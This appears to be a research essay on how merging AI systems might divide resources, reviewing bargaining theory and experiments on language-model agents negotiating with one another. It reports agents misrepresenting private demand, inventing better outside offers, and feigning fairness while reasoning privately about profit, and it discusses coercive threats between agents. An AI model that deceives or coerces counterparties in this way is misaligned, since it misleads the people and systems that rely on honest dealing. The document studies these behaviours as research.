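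*Focal Points and Payoff Information* found that focal cues helped more when players didn't know the exact payoffs. Two merging systems that know each other's goals precisely are therefore unlikely to base their shares on an arbitrary feature of the situation, such as which system made contact first.

A cue about what each side contributed is more promising. In a third experiment that Isoni and colleagues describe, two players could pool their cards to collect £10 for four aces. When each held two aces, 95% of players asked for £5. When one held three and the other held one, only about half asked for £5. A third of the players with one ace asked for £2.50, but only 12% of those with three asked for £7.50. Merging systems also contribute different amounts of resources, so they could disagree in the same way about whether to divide everything equally or in proportion to what each contributed.

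### How experience changes a convention

Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, tested whether expectations alone could keep a division in place. Pairs of players bargained over lottery tickets, with a prize of $40 for one player and $10 for the other. Without knowing it, the players played their first 15 games against a computer. In one group, the computer taught the $40 players to accept about 20% of the tickets and the $10 players to expect about 80%. In another, it taught both to expect half. The players then bargained with one another and could see how their opponents had done in recent games. Players with different expectations got different payoffs, although the game was the same.

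Some conventions are more durable than others. In *Focal Points and Bargaining* (1993), Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues had 16 groups of 12 people play a game in which both sides state demands at the same time and get them only if they are compatible. They chose a set of feasible payoffs for which four bargaining rules give very different answers.

| Rule | Player 1's lottery tickets | Player 2's lottery tickets |
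|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Nash | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| Utilitarian | 9.9 | 2.1 |

In ten practice rounds against a computer, each group learned to play close to one of these outcomes. They then played 40 rounds against one another, switching partners and roles. Groups that started at the egalitarian or utilitarian outcome moved away from it, and all the groups ended near a narrow range of equilibria that included the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes. They did so because the experimenters had blurred the edge of the feasible set, as Nash suggested in 1953, so that slightly excessive pairs of demands sometimes succeeded. The typical player responded to differences in expected winnings of about a tenth of a penny.

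After the experiment, the players said what they thought was fair. The typical answer in each group was close to what that group had ended up playing, so people's ideas of fairness may partly reflect the bargains they are used to. But the game was abstract, and people may give up a norm less easily outside the laboratory. A display also helped players find their most profitable demand. Removing that help made little difference, though the experimenters tried this only with groups that started at the egalitarian outcome.

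### Which conventions last

In *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993), the economist H. Peyton Young modelled how a population could arrive at a convention without anyone planning it. Applied to AI systems, the model would have one large population of systems like A and another of systems like B. Pairs made up of one system from each population would meet repeatedly, and both systems would demand a share of a new stock of resources. If their demands were compatible, both would get what they asked for, and otherwise neither would get anything. Before making a demand, each system would look at a random sample of the other population's past demands and choose its best reply. Occasionally, a system would make a different demand by mistake.

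Any division can become a convention. If every B has demanded half, an A can do no better than demand half too. But a run of mistakes can overturn a convention, and some conventions take fewer mistakes to overturn than others.

Suppose the convention is an equal split, and some Bs mistakenly demand 51%. An A that demands 50% gets nothing from them, so it does better to demand 49% once enough of the Bs in its sample have demanded 51%. Zeuthen's account of concessions uses the same comparison, but with the risk of a breakdown instead of the frequency of such demands. Losing a percentage point lowers a B's utility by a smaller proportion than an A's, so a B gives way after fewer mistaken demands from the other side. A's share therefore tends to rise until its goal gets two thirds of the resources.

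Young proved that if mistakes are rare and the populations interact for long enough, they spend almost all their time close to the Nash bargaining outcome, even though nobody in the model knows Nash's rule or the other side's utility function.

A's share also depends on how many precedents each population samples. If the As sample twice as many past demands as the Bs, it takes twice as many mistakes to change what they demand, and A's goal ends up with 80% of the resources. If members of the two populations can change places, both sides contain the same mixture of attitudes to risk, and the stable convention is an equal split.

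Van Huyck, Battalio and colleagues (1995), in *On the Origin of Convention*, had people play a symmetric bargaining game and found behaviour roughly consistent with a model in which conventions develop over time. But A and B merge only once, and the drift towards Nash's outcome can take a very long time. Young's model is more relevant to a future in which many AI systems make many deals and can see the terms of earlier ones. The first few mergers might then set a lasting convention.

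### AI systems trained with different norms

Two developers could each train an AI system to divide gains fairly but use different definitions of fairness. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem with small learning agents. In one of its games, two players repeatedly choose between two options. If both choose the first, one player gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose the second, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ they get nothing. The first option has the larger total, but the second is better for the worse-off player. If a single fair coin toss decides which option both play, they get 3 and 1.5 on average, the outcome that Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both pick.

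The researchers compared two bargaining games, this one and a more complicated one, with two games that have only one obvious way to cooperate. One of those was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains in the short run by betraying the other. In the more complicated bargaining game, two players move around a grid and collect coins. They can collect some coins only together, and these coins benefit one player more than the other. The disadvantaged player can also take other coins alone, which makes the result more equal but lowers the players' combined payoff.

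In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually still cooperated with each other. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse than jointly trained agents when their standards of fairness matched and much worse when they differed. In the coin game, some agents mistook a partner's attempt to follow a different standard for cheating and punished it.

Stastny and colleagues then built agents that could follow more than one standard. If such an agent detects that its partner is following a different standard, it chooses again at random from the standards it accepts. Two of these agents failed to coordinate only if they had no standard in common. But a partner that accepts fewer standards can exploit a flexible agent. If one agent accepts both the largest total and a more equal outcome, and its partner accepts only the more equal one, they always end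 up with the more equal one.

In the running example, suppose A proposes Nash's division, which gives its goal two thirds of the resources, and B proposes an equal split. Each can either insist on its own proposal or accept both. If both are flexible, each proposal is equally likely to win. If only one insists, its proposal wins, and if both insist, they get nothing. A then does better by insisting if the chance that B will insist is below 14%, and B does better by insisting if the chance that A will is below 10%. Each has much less to gain by winning than to lose if there is no deal, so each should usually be flexible. If they insisted at these rates, B 14% of the time and A 10%, the merger would fail only about 1.4% of the time.

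The experiments are early evidence from simple agents that knew each other's rewards exactly and couldn't discuss which standard to use. Stastny and colleagues suggested training agents that could deliberate together about the principles behind different bargaining solutions. Even those agents could disagree for other reasons, such as different beliefs about the world.

### Would unrelated AI systems share a convention?

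AI systems may share a fairness convention partly because developers train them on much of the same human writing. Two merging systems would then know the same precedents, and each would know that the other knew them. Schelling's argument requires only shared expectations, so a system could accept an equal split or Nash's rule without thinking it fair, if it expected its partner to accept nothing else.

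Mathematical simplicity is another reason, and it could apply even to systems whose training had nothing in common. Treutlein gives it as one reason for treating Nash's rule as a focal point. Equal division is simpler still, and people in the experiments often chose it.

But an equal split needs a measure of what the parties are splitting. Roth's players mostly agreed on equal tickets when tickets were the only measure that both could use. When both knew the money prizes, they had two kinds of equality to choose from. AI systems that could read each other's source code before merging might have many more, including equal resources, equal gains on some utility scale and shares in proportion to what each contributed. Knowing more about each other could therefore make it harder for them to agree on a focal point.

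Common training data doesn't settle which convention applies either. Human writing contains arguments for all of these divisions, and a capable system could find the one that suits its goal. Developers also adjust their systems after initial training, and a company that sells negotiating agents has a reason to make them insist on favourable conventions. Two copies of the same model with different goals would probably recognize the same possible conventions but still disagree about which one to use.

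Unrelated AI systems would most plausibly share a short list of conventions rather than a single one. This would still let them rule out demands that no recognized principle supports. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player prefers the latter, but no impartial standard would recommend it.

Two systems might also compromise between the conventions on the list, as people in the lottery-ticket experiments sometimes did. If A argues for Nash's division and B argues for an equal split, meeting halfway would give A's goal 58.3% of the resources. A would do better to argue for the largest total utility, which would give its goal 75% on the original scales and raise the midpoint to 62.5%. If A could also double its utility numbers, that rule would give its goal 93.75% and raise the midpoint to 71.9%. Systems that expected to compromise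 this way would first have to agree on which conventions and scales either side could use.

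## How language-model agents divide gains in experiments

Experiments can help show whether AI systems would split gains equally, use Nash's division or give the stronger one whatever it demands. Since 2025, researchers have run many thousands of negotiations between language-model agents over prices, supply contracts, meeting times and coloured chips. In almost all of them, a prompt sets each agent's goal, and the agents keep their separate goals after the deal. The results are so far only indirect evidence about mergers, but they show how present AI systems bargain with one another.

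### Two experiments with a known best result

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a seller makes a product for 30 a unit and a buyer resells it for 60. For up to ten rounds, they take turns proposing a quantity and a payment, and both get nothing if they don't agree. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40.

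The main experiment varied whether demand was high or low, which side made the first offer, and which of four pairs of discount factors the two sides had. Each model bargained against a copy of itself 15 times in each of the 16 combinations, for a total of 2,160 negotiations across all models. The prompt gave both agents the payoff formulas and both discount factors, but not the best strategy. Liang and Xu could calculate the best strategy because the game, which adds the buyer's private information to Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, has a known equilibrium.

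The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains before discounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium, and after discounting they lost about a third of the gains.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied groups of three players who trade chips. Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for each of the other colours. The players take turns proposing trades, nine in total, and each earns the increase in the value of their own chips.

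In this experiment, 216 people played 144 games. The researchers then replayed the games from the same starting positions with groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and groups of Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents were programs that estimated the other players' values, updated the estimates after every acceptance or refusal, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain. The benchmark was the largest total gain possible without leaving any player worse off.

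| Players | Share of the largest possible gain | Typical offer |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% | Ask for more chips than they give; often refused |
| People and GPT-4o agents | 54–69% | People trade one chip for one; GPT-4o agents give more than they ask for |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro agents | 42–45% | Give more than they ask for |

People and GPT-4o agents achieved similar totals through very different trades. People tended to trade one for one, which equalized the number of chips exchanged, visible to everyone, but not their value, which was private. Roth's players likewise split lottery tickets equally when they didn't know each other's prizes. The language models sometimes offered as many as five chips for one, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. Qian and colleagues warn that a greedier opponent could exploit this, but they never had different types of player trade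 with each other, so the experiment doesn't show how much such an opponent would gain.

### Equal shares or bargaining power

In the supply-contract game, bargaining power comes from patience. The next table gives the buyer's share of the gains in the two most lopsided conditions. The last column covers 1,440 further negotiations, in which Liang and Xu paired the three companies' strongest models with one another.

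| Discount factors (buyer, seller) | Equilibrium | Each model against its own copy | Strongest models of different companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.9 | 13% | 40% | 46% |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 91% | 71% | 81% |

The more patient side gets a larger share, but by much less than the theory predicts. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, switching the advantage from the seller to the buyer raised the buyer's share by 31 percentage points, compared with a predicted 78. In the extreme cases, all nine models divided the gains more evenly than predicted.

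The experimental conditions and the model's tier together explained only about 15% of the variation in shares, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained part. The company that made the model may explain some of the rest. When both sides used the same model, the buyer got 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. An average close to one half can therefore hide large biases in opposite directions.

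Agents also offer fairly equal splits in the ultimatum game, where the equilibrium gives the responder almost nothing. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) had language models play the game with personas taken from survey data. The average offer was 41 out of 100, within the range common among people, and responders were much more likely to refuse low offers. Because the prompts asked the models to be particular people, these results are better evidence that models can imitate human bargainers than that an agent with its own goal would bargain like a human.

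The first offer can matter more than fairness or power. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) tested six models in three bargaining games from NegotiationArena, a 2024 test environment. In one game, a buyer and a seller who know only their own valuations haggle over a price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played this game 100 times against itself. The rank correlation between the opening offer and the final price, both measured relative to the two valuations, was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini.

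The sellers' opening prices clustered at 50 and other multiples of five, whatever the item was worth to them. These round numbers resemble focal points, but one side chose the number and the other failed to move far from it. An opponent who knew that the other side would stay near the opening price would open with a more extreme one.

The split also depended on how much there was to divide. The seller got the larger share when the gap between the two valuations was small, and the buyer got it once the gap passed about 50 for Claude and 65 for Gemini. A rule that always splits the gain equally would not produce this shift.

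Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a similar dependence on opening offers in negotiations over several issues. Final agreements followed those offers more closely than they followed each agent's priorities. When agents were told what their partner valued, they described those preferences accurately but didn't reliably get better deals. Calculating a Nash outcome requires the trade-offs between issues that these agents neglected, so access to each other's utility functions may not be enough for two such systems to reach the Pareto frontier.

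### Whether a more capable model takes more

Within one company's range of models, the more capable one gets a larger share of the gains. Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini and had each model play both buyer and seller. The table gives the buyer's share.

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

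GPT-5.2 got more than GPT-5-mini would have in either role and against either opponent. When selling to GPT-5-mini, it held out 0.43 rounds longer.

Across companies, the pattern is less tidy. The next table averages each model's share over its negotiations with the other two companies' strongest models.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 48% | 57% |
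| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | 27% | 44% |

When Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, the buyer took 91%, and its results against other models show that this was mainly because it is a weak seller. A model's share against its own copy is therefore a poor guide to how it would do against another system, yet much of this research uses copies. Liang and Xu conclude that capability determines how much value the agents create, while the company that made the model matters more for who gets it. But they compared the top model in each company's range, and those models may not be equally capable, so part of the difference between companies could be a difference in capability.

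Other experiments also found lopsided results. In the buyer and seller game of Ríos and colleagues, each model played 20 games in each role against each of the six models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one that tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. GPT-4.1 mini earned little in either, although it scores close to GPT-4.1 on general benchmarks. *The Automated but Risky Game*, a 2025 paper on agents that haggle over consumer goods, found that the choice of seller's model affected prices more than the choice of buyer's model. In Project Deal, an Anthropic demonstration described by Liang and Xu, Claude agents traded employees' personal belongings on their behalf, and the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less.

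Weaker models sometimes accept deals that are worse for them than no deal. In the supply-contract game, agents had instructions to refuse any contract that would lose them money. The oldest or smallest model from each company was involved in loss-making agreements 19.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and 0% for the strongest. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 36%. Every bargaining solution that respects the disagreement point assumes that a party can recognize a bad deal and refuse it.

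Capable agents usually reach agreements, but not necessarily good ones. *From Chats to Markets*, a 2026 benchmark of negotiations over contracts with several terms, found that between 0.6% and 8.2% of talks ran out of time, depending on the model. But the three best models, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 35 to 42, far below the theoretical maximum. The supply-contract agents did much better, perhaps because their contracts had only a quantity and a payment and the prompt supplied every formula. A merger would involve many more terms and no such formulas.

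### Alternatives, deadlines and threats

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, tested whether a stronger bargaining position brings a better price. A buyer who will pay at most $235,000 for a house bargains with a seller who will accept no less than $225,000. When people played, the median price was $230,000, halfway between the two limits. Four small OpenAI models each played 100 games against themselves and settled at median prices between $225,000 and $228,500.

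The researchers then changed the prompts so that one side or both had a good alternative and plenty of time, or a poor alternative and a pressing deadline. These prompts also described the house and recent sales nearby. The next table shows the seller's share of the $10,000 gain, calculated from the median prices.

| Who is strong or weak | What should happen to the seller's share | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
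|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | Rise | 75% | 100% | 0% | 13% |
| Weak seller | Fall | 75% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Strong buyer | Fall | 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Weak buyer | Rise | 88% | 100% | 0% | 88% |

Two of the models gave the same result whichever side had the stronger position, and o4-mini's seller did far better when its position was weak. Only GPT-4.1-mini reacted sensibly, and only to changes in the buyer's position. Without the description of the house, GPT-4.1-mini's median price fell to the seller's minimum in all six scenarios, a larger effect than any alternative or deadline had.

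An agent can be right to ignore an outside option, because in Rubinstein's model the option matters only if it is better than the deal the agent would get anyway. But a deadline that hurts one side more should move the price, and no theory of bargaining predicts that a weak seller will get everything. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but that is hard to establish with four small models from one company. The larger models in the supply-contract game did respond to patience, though less than they should have.

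The o4-mini agents also made up a better offer from elsewhere 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people. An AI that could inspect the other side's records would be harder to fool this way.

There is very little evidence about threats between agents. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) instructed an agent to coerce another in a negotiation over a meeting time, and found that it lost most of its gains because some talks ended without a deal. In Nash's theory of threats, talks never fail, because both sides know what would follow a refusal and always prefer the deal. The targets in these failed talks could have refused because they followed Yudkowsky's policy of sometimes refusing unfair demands, or because they were offended or confused.

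### Prompts and personas

A person can tell their bargaining agent to be more or less patient than they are. Liang and Xu studied this by varying the discount factor in one agent's prompt while keeping the opponent's at 0.9. They scored the results with the person's true discount factor.

When the true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did best as sellers if the prompt gave it as 0.9. This fits the theory, in which a party gains by seeming more patient than it is. When the true factor was 0.9, all nine did best as sellers with an accurate prompt, but five did better as buyers if the prompt made them less patient than their principals. A perfectly rational bargainer would never benefit from that. One possible explanation is that more patient agents prolong the talks. When the seller's factor was 0.9, negotiations lasted an average of 3.39 rounds if the buyer's prompt also gave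 0.9 and 3.09 rounds if it gave 0.7.

Some results changed when agents could exchange only numbers instead of talking. The share that GPT-5-mini got as a buyer against itself rose from 42% to 51%, while Google's two newer models shifted towards sellers. The overall differences between companies remained, as they did when the prompt didn't mention discounting. This suggests that a model's bargaining style comes partly from its training, and that developers unintentionally give their systems some bargaining power or take some away.

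Ordinary instructions about how to think seem to have less effect. Qian and colleagues had the models draft several proposals and then choose among them in a separate step, which didn't substantially improve the results. But the people who write the prompts can make a large difference. Qian and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people wrote instructions for their own agents, and outcomes varied more than when people negotiated directly. Liang and Xu describe an open competition with 286 prompt writers and 182,812 negotiations, in which the prompt's strategy was a central influence on the results and warm language helped agents reach agreement.

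Researchers could study personas more precisely by assigning agents levels of warmth and dominance on continuous scales and pairing every combination with every other, as Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*. They have no results yet, and they caution that raising warmth from 60 to 70 may not have the same effect as raising it from 70 to 80, and that the same setting may produce different behaviour in different models. A persona can also hide an agent's goal. Some of Liang and Xu's agents appealed to fairness in their messages while reasoning privately about their own profit.

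Honesty also varies by model. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two models in an auction where nobody can gain by misstating what an item is worth to them. In 30 trials each, one model always bid its exact value, while the other did so 3.3% of the time but usually came close. In the supply-contract game, buyers could gain by lying, and those with high demand sometimes posed as buyers with low demand. Liang and Xu's coding of the agents' reasoning flagged misrepresentation in an average of 13.8% of turns for high-demand buyers and 1.3% for low-demand ones. AI systems would have the same incentive to lie in a merger that relied on each side to report its own utility function.

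### What carries over to a merger

In most of these experiments, agents value money or points in proportion to the amount. If neither side has a fallback and both are equally patient, Nash's rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and the egalitarian rule then all prescribe an equal split. An equal split therefore can't show which rule, if any, the agents were following. It also can't show what would happen to a system like B, which gets less under Nash's rule because its returns diminish.

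The agents also have little at stake. An agent is prompted to sell a house for as much as possible, but nothing it cares about outside the conversation depends on the price. Some sellers in Shah and colleagues' experiment revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. A system that acquired its goal in training might bargain harder. The experiments also provide almost no evidence about the contests to commit that Schelling described, because no agent could bind itself to a threat or a final offer.

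The differences in bargaining style are more relevant because they suggest that two systems could have unequal exponents in Nash's rule even if they were equally patient. Gemini 3 Pro got 55.7% of the gains against GPT-5.2, averaged over both roles. If we treat that figure as a rough exponent, a System A with Gemini's advantage would get 71.5% of the resources for its goal instead of 66.7%, and a System A with GPT-5.2's disadvantage would get 61.4%. Each change is about as large as the difference between Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. But the advantage might not last, since Liang and Xu expect the exact shares to change whenever a company updates its models.

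The tendency to divide gains equally could be dangerous if systems negotiate over weights. They might agree on 0.5 and 0.5 because those weights look fair. In the running example, equal weights would give A's goal either three quarters of the resources or none, depending on the scale of B's utility.

### An experiment on merging

A direct test could use the running example, in which a fixed budget is divided between two projects. One agent would get System A's goal and the other System B's. They would negotiate a written goal for a successor instead of a price. The researcher would then end both agents' runs, give the whole budget to a third agent that has seen only the written goal, and score that agent's actions with the original utility functions.

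The researcher would first need to check that the successor follows the weights it is given. With weights of 0.464 and 0.536, it should spend two thirds of the budget on A's project. If it doesn't, the final division would reflect its mistakes as well as the bargain.

Changing the fallback and the available options would separate the rules that existing experiments can't tell apart. If both sides get 0 without a deal, A's project should get 50% of the budget under an equal split, 61.8% under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and 66.7% under Nash's. If A's project can use at most 70% of the budget, its Kalai–Smorodinsky share falls to just under 50%, while its Nash share stays the same. Swapping the fallback from (0.4, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.4) would test whether the agents take their fallbacks into account, because it would cut A's share by about 25 percentage points under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash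 rules but leave an equal split unchanged.

If A's share typically varied by 15 percentage points between runs, about 75 runs with no fallback would give an 80% chance of telling Nash's rule from the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

Half of the pairs would negotiate over weights and half over shares of the budget. In some runs with weights, the prompt would double B's utility numbers. Agents that understood what weights do would adjust them and reach the same division. The researcher could also add a small budget for a third project that serves both goals and that neither agent knew about, to see whether the written goal covers it in a way both would have accepted.

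To make B's threat binding, the software running the experiment could carry out the raid automatically if the talks fail. Nash's theory predicts that the threat lowers A's share only if B can't back out of it. Another version could give A a surrogate goal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) explores this approach with written threats, such as one against a mayor who controls a city contract.

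Every pair of models should play both roles, because testing a model in only one can be misleading, as Qwen3-Max's results show. Some pairs should also get their goals through training instead of a prompt. For example, researchers could reward one copy of a model across many unrelated tasks for funding the first project, and another copy for funding the second. If the trained agents held out for more than the prompted ones, the existing experiments would understate how hard AI systems with goals of their own would bargain.
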